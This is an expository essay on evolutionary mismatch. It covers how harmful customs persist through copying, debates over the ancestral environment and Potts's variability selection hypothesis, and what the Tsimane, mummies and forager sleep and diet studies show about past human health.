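Conflicting interests can also delay repairs, because a company that profits from a harmful product has a reason to oppose them. But companies can also profit from repairs, as makers of glasses do. Laland and Brown suggested in 2006 that diet pills or other medication might eventually deal with the craving for salt, fat and sugar. Drugs that reduce appetite, such as semaglutide, now partly do this.

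### How harmful customs spread

Laland and Brown accept that some human behavior is not adaptive. They count the taste for salt, fat and sugar as a case of adaptive lag, and also mention destructive drug abuse and religious beliefs that require abstinence. They draw on Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who study cultural evolution, to explain how harmful culture can spread.

Richerson and Boyd start from the fact that finding out which customs work takes time and can be dangerous. People can avoid this by copying others, but a habit of copying that helps on average will sometimes spread a harmful custom. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives an example of why people copy customs even when they cannot see the point of them. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it safe by leaching and toasting it at length. Amounts of cyanide too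 small to taste still do serious damage over the years, so a cook who relied on taste might stop early and slowly poison the family. Following tradition would prevent this, but it would also preserve any useless or harmful steps.

In medicine, for example, the treatments that spread through a population are not always the most effective. *Evolutionary ethnobiology and cultural evolution* cites work by Tanaka and colleagues on why this happens. One reason is that a patient whose remedy fails stays ill and keeps using it for longer, which gives more people a chance to copy it.

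*Cultural group selection and human cooperation* questions whether people copy so blindly. If copying often led to harmful behavior, selection should eventually have favored people who copied more selectively. Alternatively, copying rules might have worked well in ancestral conditions but misfire in new ones, or cognitive limits might prevent people from doing better. In the first case, Richerson and Boyd's account becomes a mismatch explanation itself, and Laland and Brown would be relying on mismatch to explain the exceptions to their theory.

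Competition can also keep harmful practices going. *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand* compares some burdensome customs to the weapons and ornaments that animals evolve. A larger weapon helps an animal against its rivals, but once they all have larger weapons, every animal carries the burden and none has an advantage. People might understand this and still be unable to stop, because anyone who gave up the practice alone would lose out.

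### Customs that outlast their conditions

In a cultural mismatch, people keep copying a custom that was useful when it began, although conditions have changed and it no longer helps or even does harm. *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior* (Nunn, 2022) uses a simple model to explain why this happens even when copying is a sensible strategy.

In the model, each generation chooses between two actions, only one of which suits the current state of the world. The right action pays β and the wrong one pays −β. With probability Δ in each generation, a shock resets the world, which is then equally likely to be in either state. Some people pay a cost κ to learn the current state, so they always earn β − κ. Traditionalists pay nothing and copy a random member of the previous generation. If nearly everyone learns, copying works well because most people are worth copying. If nearly everyone copies, hardly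 anyone checks whether the old action still works, and copying pays little. The two strategies pay equally when the proportion of traditionalists is

*x* = (κ − Δβ) / (κ(1 − Δ)).

For example, if the right action is worth 1, learning subtracts 0.2 and the chance of a shock is 5 percent, about 79 percent of people will be traditionalists.

Suppose the world changes and then stays the same. At first, only the learners adjust. In the next generation some traditionalists copy them, and after *t* generations the proportion of people choosing the right action is 1 − *x*^*t*, where *x* is the proportion of traditionalists. In a society where 80 percent are traditionalists, 20 percent choose correctly in the first generation, 59 percent in the fourth and 91 percent in the eleventh. Where only 20 percent are traditionalists, 96 percent choose correctly by the second generation. Even the slower society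 adjusts far more quickly than genes usually do.

At the model's equilibrium, traditionalists earn the same as learners, β − κ, which is what everyone would earn if nobody copied. Copying alone therefore does not make the society better off. The benefits that Laland and Brown expect from culture depend on people improving what they copy, as generations of manioc growers presumably did. The model does not include such improvement.

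Real customs persist in roughly this way. Nunn cites studies in which the descendants of immigrants still differ in fertility, trust and women's employment according to the country their ancestors came from. These studies are good evidence of persistence, but to demonstrate mismatch, a researcher would also have to show that people who keep the older custom do worse in the new country than similar people who drop it.

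Animals that learn from one another can face the same problem. According to *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals*, shared traditions such as the migration routes of reef fish can produce a "cultural inertia" that hinders adaptation when conditions change. For people, this limits Laland and Brown's second reason, because repairing the damage done by earlier culture requires new solutions, and a society that relies heavily on tradition will usually be slow to adopt them.

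## Whether there was one ancestral environment

A mismatch explanation compares modern life with the environment in which a trait evolved. Several critics reply that humans never had one such environment. The anthropologist Robert Foley argued in the 1990s that human traits arose at different times over millions of years, in different habitats, so no single place or period can be the basis for comparison. The anthropologist William Irons objected to treating the Pleistocene, the age of repeated glaciations that ended about 12,000 years ago, as if it had been uniform. David Buller complained that evolutionary psychologists think of the environment of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA) as a specific set of conditions, even though conditions kept changing.

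The critics are right that hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) did not all live in one kind of habitat. In *A synthesis of the theories and concepts of early human evolution*, Maslin, Shultz and Trauth (2015) point out that *Ardipithecus ramidus*, which walked upright to some extent 4.4 million years ago, lived among woodland and forest. This counts against the long-held assumption that hominins began walking upright because grassland replaced forest. By 2 million years ago, hominins in East Africa were using everything from open grassland to riverside forest, according to *Oldest Evidence of Toolmaking Hominins in a Grassland-Dominated Ecosystem*.

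The climate was unstable too. *Environmental Hypotheses of Hominin Evolution* (Potts, 1998) uses oxygen isotopes in the shells of tiny sea creatures, which record ocean temperature and the amount of ice on land. Over the past 700,000 years, single swings in this record were larger than the total change in its average since the late Miocene, more than 5 million years ago. The long-term cooling trend therefore leaves out most of the climate variation that any ancestral population lived through.

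### The EEA as a weighted sum

Tooby and Cosmides had already replied in 1990 by defining the environment of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA) as a statistical composite of the conditions that affected a particular trait, weighted by how often ancestors met those conditions and how much they mattered for fitness. On this definition, an EEA is not a place, and different traits, such as the immune system and the fear of heights, have different EEAs.

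A simple version of the calculation shows how many habitats can add up to one selection pressure. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of past generations that a population spent in environment *i*, and let *s*ᵢ be the percentage by which a trait raised or lowered fitness there. The overall pressure on the trait is then

*S* = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + …

Suppose a trait raised fitness by 2 percent in forest and lowered it by 0.5 percent in grassland, and the population spent 30 percent of its generations in forest. The trait's average effect per generation would be 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.25 percent, so it would slowly spread even though it was harmful most of the time.

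Bourrat and Griffiths defend this version of the EEA. They say that researchers in evolutionary medicine normally treat the EEA as a set of parameters in a model of natural selection, covering only the period that explains a trait's present form. For example, scientists who study adaptation to high altitude try to estimate how long each population has lived at each altitude. But Bourrat and Griffiths accept that Buller's complaint fits some writers, including Eaton and colleagues.

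### Gut worms, diets and group sizes

The reply works well when the relevant condition hardly changed. Bourrat and Griffiths give the example of gut worms. A population had worms in both forest and grassland, so how long it spent in each doesn't affect the weighted sum, and researchers can compare life with worms to life without them.

The reply is much less useful for diet. Ancestral diets changed with latitude, season and climate, and nobody knows the shares or the fitness effects well enough to add them up. The sum still exists in principle, but researchers can't use it to say what people are adapted to eat unless they can estimate it. Bourrat and Griffiths accept that this limits the rigorous use of mismatch explanations.

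An average can also describe conditions that hardly anyone experienced. If ancestors spent half their time in bands of 30 and half in gatherings of 150, the average group had 90 members, but selection would have favored people who coped with both sizes. We would have no reason to expect them to be happiest in groups of 90. Claims that human minds are adapted to a particular group size therefore need evidence that group size was fairly stable, or that one size mattered much more than the others.

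Defenders of mismatch explanations can often avoid this problem by making a weaker claim, that a modern condition lies outside the whole ancestral range. They then don't need to know what was typical. Past groups varied in size, for example, but no forager lived among a million strangers. This shows only that the condition is new. Researchers still have to show that it causes damage, because some new conditions, such as sleeping on softer beds than any ancestor had, apparently do little harm.

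### Why alternating climates can favor generalists

Potts's variability selection hypothesis is that unstable environments favored versatility over fit to any one habitat. Changing habitats make the EEA hard to define, but if he is right, they also made people unusually good at coping with change, which would be a reason to expect less mismatch.

The simplest argument for this idea depends on how growth multiplies. Suppose that wet and dry periods alternate, each one generation long. A specialist type multiplies by 1.6 in wet periods and by 0.5 in dry ones, while a generalist type multiplies by 1.0 in both. The specialist has the higher arithmetic mean:

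(1.6 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.05.

But a population that grows by 1.6 and then shrinks by half ends up at 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 of its original size. Its growth per period is the geometric mean:

√(1.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.89.

After ten periods, 1,000 specialists would have dwindled to about 330, while 1,000 generalists would still number 1,000. The geometric mean is the right measure here because everyone meets the same conditions at once. The arithmetic mean would be right if, in every generation, half of the specialists lived in wet places and half in dry places. The geometric mean is roughly the arithmetic mean minus the variance divided by twice the arithmetic mean, so large swings in fitness lower it even when the average is high. The weighted sum for the EEA needs the same correction, so when conditions vary over time and the effects are large, researchers should average the logarithms of fitness instead of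 fitness itself.

This example has a weakness when applied to human evolution. The main wet–dry cycle in tropical Africa lasts about 20,000 years, or 800 generations of 25 years. With the numbers above, specialists would grow from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent within 20 generations of wet weather. The generalists would die out long before the next dry phase, and evolution would produce one specialist after another. If the specialists' advantage were only 1 percent, the same takeover would need more than 900 generations, so the generalists would survive the wet phase. The argument therefore fails only when the alternation is slow and the advantage is large.

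Potts's process also involves more than the success of a fixed generalist, which does equally well everywhere because it never changes. Potts and Faith (2015), in *Alternating high and low climate variability*, describe selection for combinations of genes that let an organism change its diet or social grouping as conditions change, and that protect it in conditions its ancestors never met. In the example, such a type would multiply by 1.3 in wet periods and by 0.9 in dry ones. It grows more slowly than the specialist in wet periods, but its geometric mean is 1.08, higher than either rival's. The adaptive plasticity of barnacles and water fleas is narrower, because they switch between responses to conditions that their ancestors met often.

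Potts and Faith accept that versatile organisms may do worse than specialists in any one stable habitat and outcompete them only over many generations of instability. They think the necessary genes would take a long time to accumulate, and that an early return to stable conditions could interrupt the process. They cite experiments in which bacteria that at first competed poorly eventually won because they had more potential for further adaptation. They say the idea needs more mathematical and experimental testing.

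### Climate swings and the first appearance of species

If variability selection shaped human evolution, new species and new behavior should appear mostly when the climate was unstable. To test this, Potts and Faith first predicted the unstable times from astronomy. Earth's axis wobbles, which changes the strength of tropical rains on a cycle of about 20,000 years. The changes are larger when Earth's orbit is more elongated, which happens on cycles of about 100,000 and 413,000 years. From these cycles they derived 32 stages of high variability over the past 5 million years and focused on the eight longest, each lasting more than 192,000 years.

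They then checked the predictions against two records in sea-floor mud. The first was dust that winds carry from northeast Africa to the Arabian Sea, in amounts that reflect rainfall and wind. The spread of the dust measurements rose or fell as predicted at 53 of 60 boundaries between stages. The second was sapropels, dark layers that form in the eastern Mediterranean when heavy African rains flood the Nile. These matched the predictions at 37 of 59 boundaries, only moderately better than the half expected from guessing.

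For the evolutionary part of the test, Potts and Faith counted how many events fell within the eight long stages. These stages cover about 43 percent of the 5 million years, so some events would fall within them by chance. To estimate how many, they scattered the events randomly through time 5,000 times.

| Event | Number within the eight stages | Probability of at least that many by chance |
|---|---|---|
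| First appearance of a hominin species in East Africa | 8 of 9 | 0.024 |
| Last appearance of a hominin species in East Africa | 4 of 7 | 0.692 |
| New type of stone technology or migration out of Africa | 6 of 7 | 0.041 |

The results for first appearances and for technology and migration are encouraging, and Potts and Faith found no sign that fossils or tools survive better from unstable periods. But the sample has only nine species, and the random model treats their origins as independent. *Homo habilis* and *Homo rudolfensis* both first appear about 2 million years ago, perhaps because their origins had a common cause or because researchers have searched rocks of that age thoroughly. Such clusters make a high count more likely to occur by chance than the table indicates.

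The test also counts the origin of any hominin as a success, whether or not the new species was versatile. *Paranthropus*, a genus with massive jaws and teeth, first appears in one of the eight stages. Maslin and colleagues describe these hominins as specialists in habitat and diet, and one species survived for about a million years. One branch seems to have become more flexible and another more specialized in the same unstable climate.

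Early *Homo* provides better evidence of versatility. Potts and Faith report on pollen from the Nihewan Basin in northern China, where toolmakers lived between about 1.7 and 1.4 million years ago. At some levels, around 60 percent of the pollen came from dry grassland plants, and at others nearly all of it came from moist woodland plants. The toolmakers could evidently live in varied habitats and had not just followed a familiar one out of Africa. The pollen does not show, however, that unstable African climates had given them this ability.

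### Two lake cores in East Africa

Ocean records show regional climate, but people depend on local food and water. For instance, *Biomarker δ13C values record consistent savanna vegetation and variable alkalinity* found that the mix of plants at Olduvai in Tanzania stayed much the same for about 40,000 years while the climate alternated between wetter and drier. This was during one of Potts and Faith's eight unstable stages, yet plant foods there may have been stable.

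Potts, Dommain and colleagues (2020), in *Increased ecological resource variability during a critical transition in hominin evolution*, looked for changes in local resources. At Olorgesailie in southern Kenya, people made handaxes and other large cutting tools for about 700,000 years. By 320,000 years ago, they had switched to the smaller, more varied tools of the Middle Stone Age. They were also using pigments and obtaining obsidian, a volcanic glass, from 25 to 95 kilometers away, whereas the handaxe makers had rarely carried stone more than 5 kilometers. About 85 percent of the mammal species had also been replaced, and the largest grazing animals had disappeared.

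Erosion had removed the sediments from the time of the change, between about 500,000 and 320,000 years ago. The team drilled a 139-meter core in a neighboring basin, 24 kilometers away, where the sediments survived. The core indicates fairly stable resources until about 400,000 years ago, when fresh water, grass and tree cover began to fluctuate more and more. Both climate and movements of the Earth's crust, which broke the land into smaller basins, contributed to the change.

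Potts and colleagues suggest that unpredictable resources favored the new behavior. They support this with data on more than 150 recent hunter-gatherer societies, which tend to invest more in tools and rely more on distant allies when food is uncertain. These data make the explanation more plausible than a match in dates alone would. But the explanation still covers only one transition in one region, and no one can check whether the new tools came before or after the first large fluctuations because of the gap in the local sediments.

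A sediment core from Chew Bahir, a lake basin in southern Ethiopia, covers the past 620,000 years. Foerster, Asrat and colleagues (2022), in *Pleistocene climate variability in eastern Africa influenced hominin evolution*, estimated past wetness from the ratio of potassium to zirconium in the mud, which rises as the lake dries and becomes saltier. They divided the record into 13 episodes. Until about 275,000 years ago, long, fairly stable wet periods predominated, interrupted by some abrupt swings. The swings then became larger and more frequent until about 60,000 years ago, and even faster after that.

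Foerster and colleagues note that the oldest known Middle Stone Age tools in Ethiopia, about 279,000 years old, date from the start of the unstable period. The Kenyan evidence fits less well, because people at Olorgesailie had completed the change to Middle Stone Age tools at least 40,000 years earlier, when Chew Bahir was still in the mostly stable part of its record. The two basins are far apart and have different geology, so perhaps each population responded to its own surroundings. But if any nearby period of instability can count as the cause, a match in dates is easier to find and is weaker evidence that instability caused the change.

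Foerster and colleagues also expect that people responded to climate shifts largely through culture. Some of the shifts at Chew Bahir took less than 1,000 years, or fewer than 40 generations. People reproduce too slowly to have adapted that quickly by genetic change alone, so they probably relied on learning from one another. If so, genes may have provided a general capacity to learn, and each population would have had to work out for itself how to live in its new conditions.

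### Evidence from other mammals

If climate swings drive evolution, they should affect other animals as well as hominins. In *Plio-Pleistocene environmental variability in Africa and its implications for mammalian evolution*, Cohen, Du and colleagues (2022) combined 31 environmental records from 17 places in and around Africa. They compared the variability in these records with the rates at which large plant-eating mammals, such as antelopes, pigs and elephants, split into new species or died out in eastern Africa over the past 3.75 million years. In *Climatic variability might not drive evolutionary change as much as previously thought* (Stolte, 2022), Andrew Cohen explains that hominin fossils are too rare for this kind of analysis.

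The team corrected for gaps in the fossil record with a method that wildlife biologists use to count animals. If a species appears in the first and third of three periods, it must have been alive in the second, even if nobody has found its fossils from that period. Researchers can use such gaps to estimate how often the record misses species that were alive at the time. Potts and Faith, by contrast, treated a species' first known fossil as a reasonable guide to when it began.

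Environmental variability rose over the whole period and followed a 400,000-year cycle, which supports Potts and Faith's account of the climate. But speciation and extinction rates showed no clear trend and no significant relationship with variability (the average of 30 correlations was −0.09). A separate analysis of the Turkana Basin in Kenya and Ethiopia also found nothing significant.

This is good evidence against a strong and general effect of variability on species turnover, but the analysis would not have detected a modest effect. The main analysis had only 14 data points, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.52 to be significant, even under favorable assumptions. Each point also covered 250,000 years, about as long as one of Potts and Faith's long stages, so many points must have mixed stable and unstable periods.

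Cohen and colleagues add that animals might have responded through changes within populations, without splitting or dying out. Potts first proposed variability selection to explain how adaptations arise, and later extended it to the origin of species. A lineage could become more versatile for a million years without producing a second species. The study therefore counts more against his explanation of how species originate than against his explanation of how adaptations arise, which is the part that bears on mismatch.

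### Can variability explain a trend?

Miki Ben-Dor and Ran Barkai (2026) raise a different objection in *Through Time and Across Traits*, that climate variability has no direction. It may widen the range of responses that one set of genes can produce, but wet and dry phases cancel out, and stable stages follow unstable ones. Brain size, by contrast, roughly doubled over 2 million years, and people obtained stone from farther and farther away. An alternating climate should make versatility rise and fall unless something preserves the gains. Ben-Dor and Barkai favor a rival hypothesis, that hominins kept hunting out the largest prey and so had to become better at catching smaller animals.

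The objection is reasonable, though it concerns the structure of explanations and isn't a new test. Culture could preserve the gains, as Ben-Dor and Barkai acknowledge, but then much of the explanation would be culture instead of climate. They also point out that every other African mammal lived through the same swings and none developed as humans did. A defender can answer that hominins already had free hands and a broad diet, but this too gives variability a smaller role. Finally, large brains need a lot of energy, which an unstable climate doesn't supply.

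Ben‐Dor and Barkai also say that the hypothesis leaves out three later changes: the new tools and art of the Upper Paleolithic, the shift to a wider range of small foods, and the beginning of farming. They place Potts's unstable stages no later than the Middle Pleistocene, which ended about 130,000 years ago. But the last of the eight long stages ran from 358,000 to 50,000 years ago, almost to the start of the Upper Paleolithic, and the climate at Chew Bahir was most erratic after that. The criticism is stronger for farming, which began during the comparatively stable climate of the past 12,000 years.

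### Which modern conditions versatility covers

If variability selection made people versatile, they would tolerate a wider range of conditions than a specialist could, and some mismatch claims would become less likely. For example, it would be surprising if people were badly suited to every diet that differed from one supposed Stone Age menu, or to every climate unlike the savanna's. Modern humans have settled in deserts, rainforests and the Arctic, although they needed clothes, tools and local knowledge to do it.

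Versatility of this kind should be greatest for the conditions that varied most, such as rainfall, vegetation and available prey, which are also the conditions for which the EEA is hardest to calculate. Where a condition hardly varied, selection had little opportunity to favor people who could do without it. Worms lived in people's guts in both wet and dry periods, so an unstable climate is no reason to think that the immune system works well without them. Variability selection therefore least weakens the mismatch claims with the clearest ancestral environment.

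Sugary drinks are probably more like the example of worms than that of the weather. The supply of sweet food varied, but no change in the African climate gave people easy access to sugar every day of the year. Slot machines also remove a limit that past environments imposed. Hunting and gathering, like slot machines, reward people unpredictably, which may be why people keep trying after a run of failures, but a hunter eventually tires or runs out of animals, while a slot machine is ready for another bet within seconds. A history of droughts and floods is little help in predicting how people will respond to either product, so researchers would have to study the products' effects on users.

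Versatility may even expose people to some mismatches. A koala, which eats little except eucalyptus leaves, would probably ignore a soft drink. Humans are much more likely to drink one because they survived by trying unfamiliar foods and copying what their neighbors ate.

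## What living hunter-gatherers can show about the past

Researchers who study mismatch need to know how bodies and minds worked in the ancestral environment, but little survives from it except bones, stones and sediment. A skeleton can show that someone was tall or had bad teeth, but not what their blood pressure was or how long they slept. Researchers therefore measure blood pressure, sleep and similar traits in living foragers and small-scale farmers, and use the results as a proxy for the past.

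Researchers draw three different conclusions from measurements of living foragers. Some infer that foragers preserve an ancient way of life, so their customs are evidence of what Pleistocene people did. Others infer only that foragers share certain conditions with Pleistocene people, such as hard daily exercise or nights without electric light. The most modest conclusion is that foragers show how human bodies function without industrial food and machines. Only the claim about customs depends on foragers' way of life having changed little since the Pleistocene. Researchers can learn little about Pleistocene cooking from a village that took up manioc farming 1,000 years ago, but they may still be able to study the arteries of people there who are on their feet all day.

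### Arteries in the Bolivian Amazon

The Tsimane, about 16,000 people who live along a tributary of the Amazon in Bolivia, are the best-known example. In *Coronary atherosclerosis in indigenous South American Tsimane*, Kaplan, Thompson and colleagues (2017) used CT scans to measure calcium in the arteries that supply the heart, where it builds up in the fatty deposits of atherosclerosis. A calcium score of zero means almost no risk of heart disease, and a score above 100 indicates significant disease. Of 705 Tsimane aged 40 or older, 85 percent scored zero and 3 percent scored above 100. The table compares these results with those from a large American study.

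| Age | No calcium: Tsimane | No calcium: Americans | Score above 100: Tsimane | Score above 100: Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45–54 | 92% | 75% | 1% | 6% |
| 55–64 | 83% | 55% | 2% | 17% |
| 65–74 | 72% | 36% | 8% | 34% |
| 75 and over | 65% | 19% | 8% | 51% |

By this measure, an 80-year-old Tsimane has the arteries of an American in their mid-fifties. The team also looked into 50 recent adult deaths and found only one that might have been a heart attack.

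The Tsimane hunt, fish and gather, but they do not live as people did in the Pleistocene. They also clear forest with metal axes to grow rice, plantains, manioc and corn, and some hunt with guns. Rice and plantains reached the Americas only after Columbus. Carbohydrates supply 72 percent of their calories, so their healthy hearts are evidence against the idea that eating starchy crops is enough to seriously damage the arteries.

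The study supports the modest conclusion about life without industrial food and machines. Tsimane men are physically active for six to seven hours a day and women for four to six. They eat little fat and rarely smoke. Kaplan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how much each of these habits contributes.

Unusual genes are an unlikely explanation. The Tsimane's average level of LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, was about 71 milligrams per deciliter between 2004 and 2011 and 91 by the time of the scans, a rise too fast for genetic change to explain. In the meantime, small gasoline motors had made it easier to reach the market town by river. The neighboring Moseten are closely related to the Tsimane but have more access to towns. Their average LDL is 106, and 18 percent of them are obese, compared with 5 percent of Tsimane, according to *Very Low Prevalence and Incidence of Atrial Fibrillation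 among Bolivian Forager-Farmers*.

### Age, infection and survival

Comparisons like this can easily mislead, because foragers and city dwellers also differ in age, infections and their chance of surviving to old age.

Suppose that in two populations a disease affects 1 percent of people under 50 and 20 percent of people over 50. If a tenth of the first population and two-fifths of the second are over 50, their overall rates are 2.9 percent and 8.6 percent. The second population appears about three times as sick, even though people of the same age face the same risk in both. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this error by comparing people of similar ages.

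Critics have often said that foragers avoid heart disease only because they die at 30 or 35. Konner and Eaton reply that these ages are averages, which mostly reflect deaths in childhood. If 40 percent of people die at an average age of 2 and the rest at an average of 55, life expectancy at birth is only about 34, even if nobody dies at that age. Among the Tsimane, the most common age of death for adults is 70.

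But the Tsimane who reach 70 may be unusually hardy, and their hardiness might explain their clean arteries. We can roughly estimate from the table how strong this effect would have to be. At ages 65 to 74, 64 percent of Americans had some calcium. Suppose 100 Tsimane would have had the same rate if all had lived that long, so 64 would have had calcium and 36 would not. To bring the rate among survivors down to the observed 28 percent, at least 50 of the 64 would have to die early while all 36 of the others lived. Infections and accidents are very unlikely to be that selective, so early deaths can explain only part of the difference.

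Infection is a more serious complication. About two-thirds of Tsimane adults have intestinal worms at any given time, and half of those scanned had high levels of a protein that indicates inflammation. In rich countries, inflammation is associated with heart disease. *Inflammation and Infection Do Not Promote Arterial Aging* (Gurven, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) had found that the two need not go together in lean people. Inflammation may damage arteries only when cholesterol is high, or parasites may change the immune system in ways that protect the heart. Kaplan and colleagues found lower calcium scores in people with more interleukin 5 and interleukin 10, two immune signals that the body produces in response to worms and other triggers. If worms do protect arteries, diet and exercise explain less of the Tsimane's arterial health, and an office worker who copied their habits would benefit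 less than the table suggests.

### Artery disease in mummies

Mummies also provide evidence about arterial disease in past populations. In *Atherosclerosis across 4000 years of human history*, Thompson, Allam and colleagues (2013) scanned 137 mummies and found probable or definite atherosclerosis in about a third of them. It was present in 29 of 76 Egyptians, 13 of 51 Peruvians, 2 of 5 Ancestral Puebloans from the American Southwest and 3 of 5 Unangan hunter-gatherers from the Aleutian Islands. The team concluded that atherosclerosis is an inherent part of human aging and does not depend on any particular diet or lifestyle.

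The mummies are good evidence against Konner and Eaton's earlier suggestion that the disease might be a modern one. They are much weaker evidence of how common it was, since three cases among five Unangan are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. None of the mummies was from the Pleistocene, and three of the four groups farmed.

Konner and Eaton object that embalmers mostly worked for the rich, who could afford fatty food and idleness. Their objection has become less convincing because a larger follow-up, summarized in *How Old Is Atherosclerosis?* (Crawford 2024), found calcium in the arteries of almost 40 percent of mummies, including people outside the elite.

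They make a better point about which arteries are involved. In the 2013 study, 96 percent of the mummies had no calcium in the arteries of the heart, and almost 60 percent of those over 50 had none in any artery. In a study in Rotterdam, only about 3 percent of people had none. The Dutch participants' average age, in the early seventies, exaggerates the contrast, as does the fact that mummified hearts do not always survive well enough to examine. But the findings from the mummies and the Tsimane may not conflict. Konner and Eaton mention that elderly Tsimane and Moseten often have calcium in the arteries inside the skull. Some hardening of the arteries may be as old as humanity, even though widespread heart disease is new.

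### Sleep without electric light

Hoogland and Ploeger list changed sleep patterns among evolutionary mismatches, and many people believe that electric light, television and phones have cut sleep below its natural length. Yetish, Kaplan and colleagues (2015) tested this belief in *Natural Sleep and Its Seasonal Variations in Three Pre-industrial Societies*. They used motion-sensing watches to record 94 people among the Tsimane, the Hadza in Tanzania and the San in Namibia, for a total of 1,165 days.

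The groups averaged between 5.7 and 7.1 hours of sleep a night, near the low end of the range for industrial societies. People fell asleep about three hours after sunset, usually woke before sunrise and seldom napped. They also rarely lay awake for long in the middle of the night. Western Europeans reportedly did so before industrialization, and Yetish and colleagues suggest that the habit was a response to long northern winter nights.

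"Natural Sleep and Its Seasonal Variations in Three Pre-industrial Societies", a study of the Hadza, San and Tsimane, concludes that industrial life has not reduced sleep below what was normal for most of human evolution. This inference depends on these groups sharing with earlier humans the conditions that control sleep. If those conditions are darkness and falling temperatures, it doesn't matter whether the Tsimane grow rice. Local custom is an unlikely explanation for the findings, because sleep was similar in three peoples on two continents. But only ten Hadza took part, for about six nights each, and the San all came from one village.

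Horacio de la Iglesia and colleagues got a different result in 2015 when they compared two communities of the same traditional hunter-gatherer people in Argentina. The community with electric light slept less. Both findings could be correct. Electric light may shorten sleep while quiet bedrooms, mattresses and heating lengthen it, which would leave people in rich countries with about as much sleep as foragers.

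The findings on sleep quality support mismatch more. Fewer than 3 percent of the San and Tsimane reported regular trouble falling asleep or staying asleep, whereas 10 to 30 percent of people in industrial societies have chronic insomnia. However, neither group's language has a word for insomnia, so the interviewers had to explain it, and the answers may not be comparable. Both groups also slept nearly an hour longer in winter than in summer, so there is no single natural amount of sleep.

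### Plant and animal food in 229 societies

Claims about diet have relied most heavily on treating living foragers as relics of the past. In *Plant-animal subsistence ratios and macronutrient energy estimations in worldwide hunter-gatherer diets*, Cordain and colleagues (2000) used records of 229 hunter-gatherer societies and found that 73 percent got more than half their food from animals, while only 14 percent got more than half from gathered plants. They estimated that foragers typically got 19 to 35 percent of their energy from protein and 22 to 40 percent from carbohydrates. The popular Paleo Diet adopted these ranges.

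The records came from the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a compilation of reports on more than 1,000 societies. Many of the reports gave general impressions rather than measurements of food. More than 80 percent of the societies in the sample were North American, although humans evolved mainly in Africa. Cold places have fewer edible plants, so including many northern peoples raises the share of meat and fish. Konner and Eaton prefer a set of 179 societies in warm climates that did not hunt on horseback. The median diet there was 53 percent plants, 26 percent meat and 21 percent fish.

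In *Comparing measured dietary variation within and between tropical hunter-gatherer groups* (2023), Lieberman, Worthington and colleagues used only studies in which researchers had observed and measured what people ate. They found 15, covering 11 groups. Animal foods supplied about 8 percent of calories among the Nukak of Colombia and 96 percent among the Kunwinjku of northern Australia. Only two of the 11 groups had diets within or very close to the Paleo Diet's ranges for protein, fat and carbohydrate.

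Even careful measurements of forager diets have large errors, because foragers eat much of their food while out looking for it and share the rest widely. Studies that weighed food both in and out of camp, across seasons and years, reported about 30 percent more animal food than studies that did neither. The most thorough studies can still be wrong. The Kunwinjku apparently got 48 percent of their calories from protein, which is more than the liver can process for long, so the researchers must have missed some of the other food or overestimated the meat.

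These errors make the true range of forager diets uncertain, but they are unlikely to account for all the variation between groups. Lieberman and colleagues add that even an accurate average would not show what is healthy, because selection favors reproduction rather than long-term health. None of their groups routinely ate factory-made food with the fiber removed and sugar, salt and additives put in. Foragers therefore provide better evidence about which foods were absent from past diets than about the proportions of the foods people ate.

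### Traces of food from the Pleistocene

Archaeologists can check some of these claims directly, for example by measuring the two stable forms of nitrogen in bones. Animals keep a larger share of the heavy form than of the light one, so the proportion of the heavy form rises by about 3 to 5 parts per thousand with each step up the food chain, as from deer to wolves. Richards (2002) reviewed such measurements from Neanderthals and early modern humans in Europe, which indicate that animals supplied much of their protein.

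But bone nitrogen mostly reflects where protein came from. Starchy roots contain little protein, so someone who got half their calories from them could look almost like a pure meat eater. Eating maggots could also raise the reading. In 2025 Melanie Beasley, Julie Lesnik and John Speth measured maggots feeding on rotting flesh and found heavy nitrogen levels up to 43 parts per thousand above the standard, far higher than in fresh meat. They suggested that Neanderthals ate stored meat with the maggots still in it. Maggots are animal food too, but the result means a high reading doesn't show how much meat someone ate.

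Plants leave other traces, such as tiny grains of starch trapped in dental calculus, the hardened plaque on teeth. In 2011 Amanda Henry and colleagues found such grains on Neanderthal teeth from Iraq and Belgium, some of them apparently cooked. Excavators at Border Cave in South Africa have found charred edible roots about 170,000 years old. In 2025 Hadar Ahituv and colleagues reported starch from acorns, grass seeds, legumes and water plants on stone tools used in Israel about 780,000 years ago.

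This evidence counts against the Paleo Diet's ban on grains and legumes, but none of it shows how much of these foods people ate. A few starch grains could come from a daily staple or a single meal eaten in desperation. Isotopes can sometimes indicate how much people relied on plants. In 2024, Zineb Moubtahij and colleagues concluded that foragers at Taforalt in Morocco relied heavily on them about 15,000 years ago. Like the evidence from living foragers, the Pleistocene evidence therefore suggests that diets varied.

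### The Kalahari debate

The anthropologist Richard Lee, who began studying San foragers at Dobe in northwestern Botswana in 1963, described them as largely independent hunters and gatherers whose lives could help explain how humans evolved. In *Land Filled with Flies* (1989), Edwin Wilmsen argued that this picture was badly wrong. People had kept cattle and used iron in the region for more than 1,000 years, and nineteenth-century traders had bought ivory and ostrich feathers there. Wilmsen argued that the San were the poorest class of a regional economy rather than survivors from the Stone Age, and that many foraged because others had taken their animals and land.

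Lee and Mathias Guenther replied that Wilmsen had exaggerated the contact and misread historical sources. They disputed, for example, whether one document mentioned oxen or onions. They argued that a few pots and pieces of iron at Dobe showed trade rather than domination, and that foragers there had remained independent until fairly recently. San communities varied widely, so each side may have been right about some of them. Lee's and Wilmsen's data on diet partly agree. Lieberman and colleagues calculate that animal foods supplied 13 percent of calories in Lee's study and 9 percent in Wilmsen's.

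Contact with outsiders is common among living hunter-gatherers. About 350 Hadza still live mainly by foraging, but they trade with neighboring herders and farmers, often send their children to school, and get food from visiting tourists and anthropologists. Missionaries supplied some of the food that the Aché of Paraguay ate while researchers were measuring their diet. The Aka of central Africa smoke tobacco, a plant from the Americas.

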